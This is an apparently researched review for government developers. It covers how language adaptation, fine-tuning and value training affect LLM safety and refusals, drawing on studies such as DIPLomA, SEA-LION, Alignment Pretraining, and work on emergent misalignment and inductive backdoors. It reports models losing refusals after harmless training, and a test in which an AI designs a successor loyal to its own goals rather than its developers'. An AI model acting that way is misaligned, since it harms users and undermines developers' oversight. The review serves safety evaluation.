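A developer can also let the damage happen and then repair it. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) propose ElChat, a method for languages with some ordinary text but hardly any example conversations. Burmese, one of their seven languages, has only 472 hand-written instructions in a large public collection.

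ElChat is a three-step method that starts from an instruction-tuned model. The developer adds about 10,000 tokens that are common in the new language and continues pretraining on up to 250,000 documents. The new tokens matter because models split text in unfamiliar languages into tiny fragments. Amharic text takes 3.48 times as many steps to process with the standard vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

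Next, the developer merges the layers of the original and the adapted model. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average:

W_merged = (1 − α) W_original + α W_adapted.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but found that the simple average worked about as well.

The last step is to copy back the original weights for the special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Training on raw text, which doesn't contain these tokens, can disrupt how they work.

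Both repairs, merging and copying, helped. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the adapted version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47 with both, 0.34 without merging and 0.39 without copying. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that even with both repairs, the model scored 16 points lower than the original assistant.

The safety results are harder to interpret. ElChat scored higher than the original assistant on all three tests that Yamaguchi and colleagues class as safety, which they translated into the new languages. One measures truthfulness, and the other two measure how often a model gives a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. On those two, merging the original assistant back into the adapted model lowered the adapted model's score, because the original was the weakest of all in these languages.

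ElChat can restore a good deal of a model's ability to hold a conversation, but none of the three tests includes a harmful request. A justice ministry therefore can't tell from these results whether its assistant would still refuse to help forge a signature.

### The chat vector

When developers start from a base model, they can write their own alignment data, which is expensive, or take the alignment from the original developer's assistant by arithmetic. Huang and colleagues proposed the second option in 2024 and called it the chat vector. It relies on the fact that many companies publish a model both before and after post-training. Subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's leaves only what post-training changed. The developer adapts the base model to the new language and then adds that difference:

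W_new = W_adapted + α (W_instruct − W_base).

The number α sets how much of the difference to add. The method needs no example conversations and no further training.

Suppose a model had only three weights. Post-training changed A and C, and continued pretraining on Basque changed B and C.

| Weight | Base | Instruction-tuned | Chat vector | Basque-adapted | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
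| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

With α at 1, weight A gets exactly the assistant's value, and B keeps the value it got from training on Basque. Weight C is a problem because post-training lowered it and training on Basque raised it, so it ends up at −1.6, which is neither the assistant's value nor the Basque model's. The method works well if most weights in a real model behave like A and B, or if compromises like C do little harm, but the formula guarantees neither.

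When α is 1, adding the chat vector to the Basque model gives the same weights as adding the Basque changes to the instruction-tuned model. The second method is the shortcut mentioned at the start, in which developers train a base model on local documents and apply the resulting weight changes to its instruction-tuned version.

### Basque, Welsh and Swahili

Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, tested the chat vector on languages with little text. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that an earlier project had further pretrained on 531 million words of Basque, plus enough English to make up a fifth of the mix. They then added the chat vector from Meta's own assistant.

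For comparison, Sarasua and colleagues also fine-tuned two models the ordinary way, on about 261,000 everyday instructions translated into Basque, mixed with some in English. To measure safety, they had a native speaker translate 100 harmful requests into Basque. Native speakers judged whether each Basque answer was safe, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the English answers.

| Model | Follows instructions, Basque | Safe answers, Basque | Follows instructions, English | Safe answers, English |
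|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 15% | 7% | 81% | 94% |
| Meta's assistant, fine-tuned on translated instructions | 45% | 23% | 77% | 90% |
| Basque-adapted base model, fine-tuned on the same | 42% | 5% | 63% | 15% |
| Basque-adapted base model plus chat vector | 69% | 55% | 76% | 94% |

The result in the third row should worry a ministry most. A team that adapts a base model and then teaches it to answer everyday questions gets an assistant that is fairly good at Basque but gives safe answers to almost no harmful requests in Basque or English. Training on everyday instructions did not teach it to refuse. The chat vector came from Meta's much longer post-training, and adding it also transferred the English refusals.

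The first row shows that the original model had little safety in Basque to preserve. Meta's assistant gave safe answers to 94% of the harmful requests in English but only 7% in Basque, though part of the low Basque score may reflect answers too poor to judge. Keeping the model unchanged would therefore have left a Basque ministry with an unsafe assistant. With the chat vector, the adapted model was much safer in Basque than the original, but it still failed to give a safe answer to 45 of the 100 harmful requests. With a test of that size, the result could be off by about ten points either way.

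Sarasua and colleagues repeated the method in Welsh and Swahili, using machine-translated requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. The share of safe answers rose from 21% to 86% in Welsh and from 26% to 79% in Swahili, while English stayed at about 95%. These scores may be a little high, since GPT-4o had rated the Basque model 62% safe where people rated it 55%, but safety clearly improved in both languages.

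The method also made smaller models safer, but by different amounts. In Basque, the share of safe answers rose from 1% to 21% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, from 4% to 44% for one with 3 billion, and from 20% to 85% for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma model ended up safer than the main Llama model, which is four times its size, so model family can matter more than size.

Adding the full chat vector made the model's Basque worse. A professional translator judged 79% of the Basque answers well written with α at 1 and 88% with α at 0.6, but the model followed instructions best at 1. So some weights probably do behave like C in the example above. Post-training had changed the attention weights and the later layers most, and attention is also where Tran and colleagues found most of the change from learning a new language. Sarasua and colleagues don't report how safety varied with α,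 which a developer would most want to know before lowering α to get better Basque.

English text in the pretraining mix was essential for preserving the model's English abilities. When Sarasua and colleagues left it out and then added the same chat vector, the model followed only 10% of English instructions instead of 76%, and its safe answers in English fell from 94% to 72%. In Basque, safe answers rose from 62% to 72%, as judged by GPT-4o. The chat vector therefore stops working well if continued pretraining has moved the weights too far from the base model.

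This probably explains why the two methods' inventors disagree. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chat vector did badly on English tasks, usually worse than ElChat. But they pretrained on the new language alone and added new tokens. Under those conditions, Sarasua and colleagues' model also lost most of its English ability. A ministry that can mix English text into its pretraining data has less reason to avoid the chat vector than the ElChat results suggest.

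The main limit of the method is that the assistant and the adapted model must both descend from the same base model. A chat vector from Llama does not work on a Qwen model, because the weight in a given position does a different job in each. The developer must also have published both the base and the assistant versions. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that Microsoft withheld the base versions of its Phi-3 and Phi-4 models for safety reasons, and that the Korean model EXAONE 3.5 is available only as an assistant. The Swallow team had the same problem with OpenAI's open models. A government that wants to use a chat vector therefore has to check that both versions are available before it chooses a model.

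### What regional developers publish about safety

In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues describe version 3 of Singapore's SEA-LION project, which covers 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. They built one model from an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the other from a base model, Gemma 2 9B. Both had continued pretraining on the same 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in code.

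Ng and colleagues state plainly that this eroded the Llama model's ability to follow instructions, even with a quarter of the text in English. Meta's assistant had scored 77.0 on IFEval. The first round of fine-tuning raised the adapted model's score by 3.9 points to 62.9, which puts it at about 59 after continued pretraining. Restoring it took several more steps:

1. Fine-tuning on about 9.5 million examples, mostly English reasoning, mathematics and code.
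2. Fine-tuning on about 7.3 million more, including 5 million in Southeast Asian languages that Gemma and Qwen assistants had written. IFEval rose to 78.8.
3. Merging the results back into the pretrained model, then merging in Meta's original assistant and two related ones. IFEval reached 82.6.
4. Preference optimisation with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. Conversation scores rose in all three languages tested, but the average on regional tests fell from 58.0 to 51.3.
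5. A final merge, again with Meta's assistant, which raised the regional average to 61.8 and left IFEval at 80.4.

The finished model followed English instructions slightly better than Meta's assistant. This is good evidence that a regional project can repair the damage from continued pretraining, and the repair took only about 1,000 processor-hours. The developers went back to Meta's original weights twice, which suggests that those weights were valuable to the project.

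However, Ng and colleagues measured a recovery in usefulness. They call the SimPO step "alignment", by which they mean making answers longer, more helpful and more sensitive. Their main results cover language tasks, instructions, conversation, mathematics and reasoning, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests. Merging in Meta's assistant may have restored some of its refusals, as the chat vector did in Basque, or training on millions of helpful answers may have weakened them. Testing both SEA-LION and Meta's assistant on a few hundred harmful requests in Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian would settle the question.

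A study from Japan suggests that a country cannot assume it will avoid the problem by using a model that its own researchers built. In *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts*, Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues (2025) combined 301 social groups, such as nationalities, professions and religions, with 12 templates in Japanese. Some templates asked why members of a group are "so…", and others asked for something good, bad or harmful about them. The researchers gave the resulting 3,612 prompts to three assistants.

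LLM-jp, from a Japanese research consortium, refused 0.3% of the prompts, while Google's Gemma 2 27B refused 12.2% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B refused 29.3%. LLM-jp's answers were also the most toxic. Some of the prompts were harmless, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. But a third of the prompts asked for something bad, negative, harmful or toxic about a group, and LLM-jp refused at most about 1% of those.

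LLM-jp's developers built it in Japan rather than adapting a foreign model, so these results don't show how adaptation affects refusals. They show only that a locally built model is not necessarily safe. Nakanishi and colleagues also caution that three models are too few to separate the effect of language from other differences. LLM-jp is half the size of the Gemma model and scored lower than both rivals on a Japanese leaderboard. The foreign models also had faults. Gemma, for instance, refused more often when the prompt was about women than about men.

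### Placing alignment earlier in training

If later training weakens alignment that developers add at the end, they could try adding it earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added about 1% more text, consisting of invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

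They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one good option and one bad one. In one example, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra text chose it 9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so ordinary pretraining had left the model with almost no preference, and adding the extra text produced a strong preference for the good option.

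On questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the rate of bad choices fell from 40% to 6%, so the preference was not just memory of particular stories. Removing text about AI from the training data helped much less than adding good examples, and left the rate at 31% on the main set of questions.

Much of the difference survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave both models the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The ordinary model then chose badly 34% of the time, while the other model did so 9% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the early training, because the safety examples in post-training mainly covered misuse by people, whereas the test covered misconduct by the AI itself.

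National projects rarely pretrain a model from scratch, so the variation that matters most to them adds the invented documents after pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained a fully pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them these documents and half replay. After post-training, this model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout pretraining. A ministry could add similar documents, in its own language, to the text it uses for continued pretraining. However, the experiments were entirely in English, and nobody has yet shown that this works in a new language.

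General ability also fell slightly, from an average of 0.49 on seven tests to between 0.45 and 0.47. The results are weak evidence about refusals, because choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than declining a cleverly worded request. Tice and colleagues found that the preference survived one kind of harmless further training, but they consider it an open question whether it would survive more post-training.

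A smaller experiment gives reason for doubt. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B base model that had been through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, in this case 3,000 invented documents expressing compassion for animals. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 English examples, either everyday helpful answers or programming exercises, and scored its concern for animals on 30 English questions.

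| Training after the compassion documents | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on helpful answers | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuning on programming | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning for programming | 30.3% |

Fine-tuning on helpful answers removed a large part of the compassion, while fine-tuning on programming did not measurably reduce it. Reinforcement learning reduced it in both cases, with only 1,500 examples. Fine-tuning on helpful answers, all in English, also lowered the score on questions in Arabic, Hebrew, Vietnamese and other languages from 38.6% to 22.9%.

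Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpful answers and moral judgments use overlapping parts of the model, so training on one disturbs the other, while programming uses parts separate enough that training on it affects neither. They did not examine the model's internals to test this. The model trained on helpful answers may simply have become worse at answering in general. Those answers came from Dolly, a collection with known errors, and the model's score on control questions fell from 56% to 22%. The reinforcement learning runs used a different collection of helpful prompts and still produced a gap, which suggests that Dolly is not the only cause, but those runs also used different models to score the answers.

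All the versions had seen the compassion documents, so the experiment can't separate the loss of what those documents taught from the loss of any concern for animals Llama already had. It used one small model, 30 questions and a single automatic judge, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern still matters to a ministry, because the ministry would also fine-tune its model on helpful answers after continued pretraining.

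Differences in training probably explain why the two studies appear to conflict. Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of invented documents, compared with 3,000 short texts in the animal study. Their post-training also included 150,000 safety examples. A value that appears only a few thousand times in training and is not reinforced later is probably much easier to lose.

### Carrying built-in safety from one model to another

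Few governments can pretrain a model for safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether safety could be transferred from a model pretrained this way to other models. They used SafeLM, a small English model, as the teacher. Before pretraining it, its developers had rewritten risky web pages as safe ones and turned the worst into refusals and educational articles.

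In the method that worked, the student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token along the way. Training then reduces

Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ],

summed over possible tokens v at each position, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. The sum is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely, such as the first word of a harmful instruction. Because the student writes the text, the teacher corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. When the student instead learned from answers the teacher had written, the protection disappeared.

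All the models had also gone through ordinary safety post-training. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on harmless school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, averaged across four sets of requests.

| Model | Extra source of safety | Before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B | Its own pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
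| SmolLM2 1.7B | None | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SafeLM as teacher | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | SafeLM as teacher | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5 |

Before the mathematics training, all the models looked safe, so a test then would not have shown which would stay safe. Afterwards, SafeLM had barely changed. The models it had taught lost some of their refusals, but fewer than models given only post-training. The benefit was smaller for the Llama models, which split text into different tokens than SafeLM does and so need an extra step to match their probabilities with SafeLM's.

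SafeLM's own record is less impressive than it appears because the model is very weak. It scored 26.6% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and solved about 5% of school mathematics problems. Models taught by SafeLM gained some of its resistance without losing their own abilities, which is a more useful result. But when Shang and colleagues replaced a fifth or more of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, the SafeLM-taught model did no better than the one with ordinary post-training.

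A single pass through a set of mathematics problems is also a mild test compared with national adaptation, which for Phoenix included a trillion tokens of continued pretraining. Shang and colleagues did not try continued pretraining or a new language, and their only teacher works in English. A ministry could use their method on a Llama model today, but it would have to measure for itself how much of the protection remained after training the model on the national language.

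## Can training on local values and customs change behaviour on other subjects?

Training on a narrow set of local customs or opinions can change a model's answers on subjects the training didn't cover. The evidence comes mostly from small, uniform training sets, often of a few hundred examples, and none comes from a finished national model. In most of these experiments, the model picked up an outlook that the training examples only implied. This differs from cases where harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, in which the model loses something its original developer taught it.

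### How narrow examples can teach a whole outlook

In 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. Those training examples were harmful, but *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) showed that harmless examples can also have broad effects.

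In their experiment closest to national adaptation, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what this training changes inside a model. This tool breaks the model's internal state into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. Features related to Israel in general became more active, but features related to Israeli food did not. If the training had taught only a habit about food, the food features should have become more active.

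In two other experiments, GPT-4.1 began to give answers from an earlier period. After training on bird names that people used in the nineteenth century but not today, it said that the United States had 38 states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. After training on the German names of cities that now belong to Poland or Czechia, it answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which reuses the city names to test ways of auditing models, describes the general trait that models learn from them as nationalism.

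Betley and colleagues explain these results by asking what kind of speaker could have produced the training examples. In the language of probability,

P(outlook | examples) ∝ P(examples | outlook) × P(outlook).

The first term on the right measures how well an outlook accounts for the examples, and the second measures how readily the model adopts that outlook apart from the examples. If a modern assistant gave an outdated bird name one time in ten, it would produce the 208 examples in the training set with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁸, so the examples all but rule out a modern assistant. A nineteenth-century speaker would account for them easily, but so would a speaker who answers like one only when the subject is birds. The examples can't distinguish between these two speakers because every question in the set asks for a bird.

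The choice between them therefore depends on the second term. GPT-4.1's pretraining text included work by many nineteenth-century writers, but presumably none by anyone who held nineteenth-century views only about birds, so the broad outlook is probably easier for the model to adopt. Betley and colleagues also point to research on malicious medical advice, in which learning a narrow form of the bad behaviour required larger changes to the weights than learning a broad form that fitted the training data equally well. They offer this explanation after the fact and have no general method for predicting what a given set of examples will teach.

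### Economics answers that changed views on crime

Dish names are unusual training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material that a careful developer might approve. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the question of what a government should tax, for example, the right-leaning answer favours consumption and the left-leaning one favours capital income and wealth. The answers are in dry academic prose and mention no parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's moderation check.

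Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and asked the copies about ten subjects far from economic policy. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). Because a single judge might be biased, the researchers rescored the main results with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results barely changed.

Training on the right-leaning answers moved the average 0.19 to the right. The table shows the change for the left-leaning answers and three other training sets. Positive numbers mean a move to the left.

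| Subject | Left-leaning economics | The same, mixed with general answers | Left-leaning think tanks | Right-leaning think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Environment and nature | +0.18 | +0.14 | +0.03 | −0.14 |
| Health and medicine | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | +0.21 | +0.04 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| Average of ten subjects | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.07 |

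Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, stayed within one point of the original model's. GSM8K is only one test of general ability, but a developer who relied on it would have seen no sign of a change. Answers to trivial questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, also hardly changed, so the training did not affect all answers equally.

The think-tank columns come from text that people wrote. Graham and colleagues took 147 questions and answers from three right-leaning American organisations and 92 from two left-leaning ones. Because this text is openly political and the left-leaning set covers gun policy, it is a weaker test of how far an outlook spreads. But it does show that the effect does not depend on text written by another model.

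Training sets that looked even more ordinary also changed behaviour. Training GPT-4.1 on about 50 answers on workplace matters such as hiring and performance reviews, written in the style of a human resources consultant who stresses fairness between groups, moved it to the left about 90% as far as training on the left-leaning economics did. Tone alone also had an effect. Training on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered the model's score for firmly challenging users' dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58. The same advice in a scientist's voice raised the score to 0.82.

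### What the balanced answers reveal

Training on the balanced economics answers, which served as a control, also moved the model to the right. On the Political Compass, a public questionnaire that runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on economic matters, GPT-4.1 scored −8.38 before training, −4.00 after training on the right-leaning answers and −3.50 after training on the balanced ones. Both trained versions averaged 0.28 for extreme right-wing content on a set of provocative questions, compared with 0.09 for the original. Much of the apparent effect of right-leaning opinions may therefore come from learning to write like an academic economist.

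Another set of results from Graham and colleagues separates style from opinion better. They had a model rewrite the economics answers in a chat assistant's friendly style while keeping the arguments. They then scored how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans' on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans.

| Training answers | Academic style | Chat style |
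|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Left-leaning | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Balanced | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Right-leaning | 0.008 | −0.002 |

In the chat style, training on the balanced answers barely moved the model, while training on the other two sets moved it in opposite directions. This is the study's best evidence that the opinions themselves spread, and it doesn't rely on a model as judge. But the changes are small, and the original model leaned only slightly on this scale.

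The effect also appeared when Graham and colleagues tested the models in German with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties. The original model's answers matched the Greens most closely. Training on the left-leaning economics answers moved the closest match to Die Linke, a party further to the left, and training on the right-leaning answers in chat style moved it to the pro-market FDP. The economics answers were all in English, so a country can't assume that training in one language will change a model's outlook only in that language.

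Google's Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, changed less. Training on the left-leaning answers moved it 0.09 to the left, and training on the right-leaning answers moved it 0.04 to the right. The balanced answers moved it 0.06 to the right, more than the right-leaning answers did, so the Gemma results clearly support only the leftward effect.

### What this means for curated national data

Suppose a justice ministry wants its assistant to respect local customs, so a small team writes several hundred example answers on marriage, inheritance and dealings with officials. A reviewer might find that each answer is consistent with the law. But if all the answers are written as though children should defer to their parents and citizens to officials, they fit a speaker with a deferential outlook, who would also have views on policing and the press. A model trained on the answers might adopt those views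 too. Checking the answers one at a time would miss this, because the problem lies in the pattern across the whole set.

Jupiter-N was trained on about seven times as many examples of advice on British customs as there were answers in the economics sets, but those examples were only part of a larger mix. Without a test of even-handedness, we can't tell whether they changed the model's behaviour on other subjects.

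Narrow training doesn't always produce a coherent outlook. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 answers naming a favourite sports team. One version was trained to name teams from the American South and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both versions gave quite different political answers from the original model, but the two sets of answers were mostly similar and showed no clear political leaning.

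The original model rated its support for gay marriage 9 out of 9 with near certainty, but the retrained versions occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked why, their explanations sometimes supported the rating and at other times contradicted it or made no sense. Some of the change was therefore probably damage to the model rather than a new political view. A developer who finds that a national model's opinions have changed should ask it to explain them, because the two problems need different fixes.

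Before fine-tuning, developers can put some of the training examples in a prompt to see whether behaviour changes. A shift is a useful warning, but fine-tuning may still cause one even if the prompt does not. In the economics experiments, five examples in a system prompt moved answers about economics almost as far as fine-tuning did. On other subjects, prompting with right-leaning examples had almost no effect, although fine-tuning on them had a clear one. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* similarly reports that prompts containing the Israeli dishes, German cities or old bird names did not produce the broad change.

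### Training a model to hold chosen values

Some projects aim to change a model's values. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained 154 versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, each to match a different profile of ten basic values, among them tradition, security, power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised this list to compare cultures. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or group of related values rated important and the rest unimportant. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey.

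Each model first learned to write arguments on social issues that fitted its profile, and then to predict how strongly it should agree with statements about values. Choi and colleagues gave the finished models 3,000 toxic openings to continue and used an automatic classifier to mark toxic continuations.

| Training | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| None | 17.02% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 4.89% |
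| Grammar correction | 5.16% |
| Summarising conversations | 17.61% |
| Value profiles, average of 154 models | 30.93% |

The training arguments contained almost no toxic language. The classifier gave only five of more than 8,000 a toxicity score above 50%, so the models had not simply copied abuse from their data.

The types of harm varied with the values the models were trained on. Models trained to prize power produced more hate speech and discrimination but were less likely to help with deception, violence or invasions of privacy. Those trained to prize achievement produced less hate speech, and those trained to prize hedonism produced more sexual content and gave more help with physical harm. Choi and colleagues note that psychologists have found similar links in people, but these are correlations across 154 models, and the arguments used to train the models may account for some of them.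 For instance, the power-related arguments were often about the need to prevent violence.

The evidence that training on values makes models more harmful is weaker for direct requests. Choi and colleagues used the same 330 harmful requests as Qi and colleagues and reported scores for the three kinds of harm most strongly linked to a value. A score of 5 is the most harmful.

| Harm | Linked value | Original model | Value-trained models | Value-trained models, told to disregard the value |
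|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Self-direction | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.45 |
| Deception | Universalism | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.69 |
| Political campaigning | Universalism | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.65 |

The value-trained models scored slightly lower than the original on all three. The original was already very compliant, so it had few refusals to lose. It was probably Llama 2's base model, since its toxicity was close to what Li and Lee measured for that model and far above that of Meta's assistant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on values affects the kind of harm a model produces than that it breaks the safety training of a finished assistant.

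In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied eight models from three families, including base models, fine-tuned models and finished assistants. They chose 15 traits, such as honesty, empathy, creativity and justice. For each trait, they took existing pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed it, and used DPO to train the model to prefer that answer. They then collected answers to 6,360 prompts on political issues and had another model list the values in each answer.

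Training a model to express one trait also made it express related traits. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. Training on any of the 15 traits, including deception and violence, made the models express more empathy and approve more of what users said. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

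Most of the positive traits also made the models refuse more of the 500 harmful requests in a standard test, while deception and violence made them refuse fewer. Creativity reduced refusals the most. A ministry wouldn't expect this from a harmless-sounding trait, which is a good reason to test refusals after any change to a model's values.

These results combine training with a system prompt that told the model to express the trait, and in finished assistants most of the effect seems to have come from the prompt. The finished Mistral model expressed the intended trait in 2.8% of its answers before training or prompting, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. This DPO training was much gentler than the fine-tuning in the economics experiments, which fits the earlier finding that preference optimisation disturbs a model less, but it also taught the finished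 assistants rather little.

A prompt that assigns values to a model can make its answers more harmful without any training. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, gave models personas with strong values and asked them about controversial subjects. The average harmfulness score of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.113 to 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had selected personas and subjects that led to harmful answers, so the increase is a poor guide to the effect of typical prompts. Fine-tuning on corrected answers, which kept the persona's position but removed the harm, cut the score to 0.369. The answers still matched the persona fairly well, scoring 0.728 compared with 0.809 before fine-tuning. Training can therefore partly separate expressing a conservative or religious position from demeaning other people.

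### Closer to the average, with less variety

Another risk is that a model learns the majority's opinion and gives it to everybody. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and trust in many countries. They then gave each model details of a particular person, such as country, age, sex, class and education, told it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with those of real people from 14 countries.

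For questions with ordered options, such as a scale from "never" to "always", they scored the similarity between two answers as

similarity = 1 − |difference between the answers| / (number of options − 1).

For other questions, the score is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Cultural alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it imitates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Zhang and colleagues report both out of 100.

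Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but it also reduced diversity in every model. Real people scored 37.9 on diversity, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and the fine-tuned models no more than 10.6. One version of Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave people from Nigeria, China and Uruguay almost identical answers.

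The alignment score can reward a model for favouring majority answers and middle options. Suppose 60% of a group says yes to a question, the rest say no, and the details in the prompt don't reveal who says which. A model that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen member of the group 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time reproduces the group's split exactly, but agrees with a randomly chosen member only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. On an ordered scale with a middle option, choosing the middle also avoids very low scores, because its similarity to any other answer is at least 0.5. The fine-tuned models did tend towards majority answers and middle options.

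Zhang and colleagues propose that the loss occurs because fine-tuning compresses many cultures into a narrow set of internal patterns. Their comparison of which neurons were active before and after training is consistent with this, but the simpler explanation could account for at least part of the loss.

The study trained each model on many countries at once, whereas a national project usually trains on one. A low score for diversity between countries would matter less for a national model, because it is supposed to differ from models for other countries. The tendency to repeat the majority's answer would matter a great deal, because an assistant that scores well on a national values test might still tell a citizen from a religious or linguistic minority that the majority's custom is the country's custom. Developers should therefore compare both the average and the spread of a model's answers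 with those in the national survey.

### Would a large national corpus do the same?

These experiments could exaggerate the effect because their data differ from a national corpus. The economics sets contained 200 answers in a single voice, while Phoenix trained on a trillion tokens by many authors who disagree with one another. Such a mixed corpus fits any one outlook much less well. Continued pretraining may also have a different effect from fine-tuning, because a newspaper editorial trains the model to predict what an editor would write, whereas a fine-tuning example trains it on what the assistant itself should say.

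*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Narrow fine-tuning biased the models' internal state so strongly that the bias was visible even while they processed the first few words of random text. Graham and colleagues cite the same researchers' view that narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and tested the suggested remedy of mixing in general data.

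Adding 200 everyday and programming answers to the 200 economics answers halved the average leftward shift, from 0.20 to 0.10, but the shift remained clear in all ten subjects. The rightward shift mostly disappeared, remaining clear in only two subjects. Mixing in an equal share of general data therefore reduced the effect but did not reliably remove it.

The kind of general data may matter as much as the amount. A left-wing speaker and a neutral one could give the same answer about sorting a spreadsheet, so training on such answers should do little to remove the broader left-wing outlook. Even-handed answers on crime, religion and the environment might work better, because a partisan speaker would be unlikely to give them. This follows from Betley and colleagues' explanation, but their study did not test any remedies.

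A large corpus can also be slanted. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media and finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur and a substantial share in several other languages with little text online. A project that gathers all the text available in such a language will train on a good deal of state media without choosing to.

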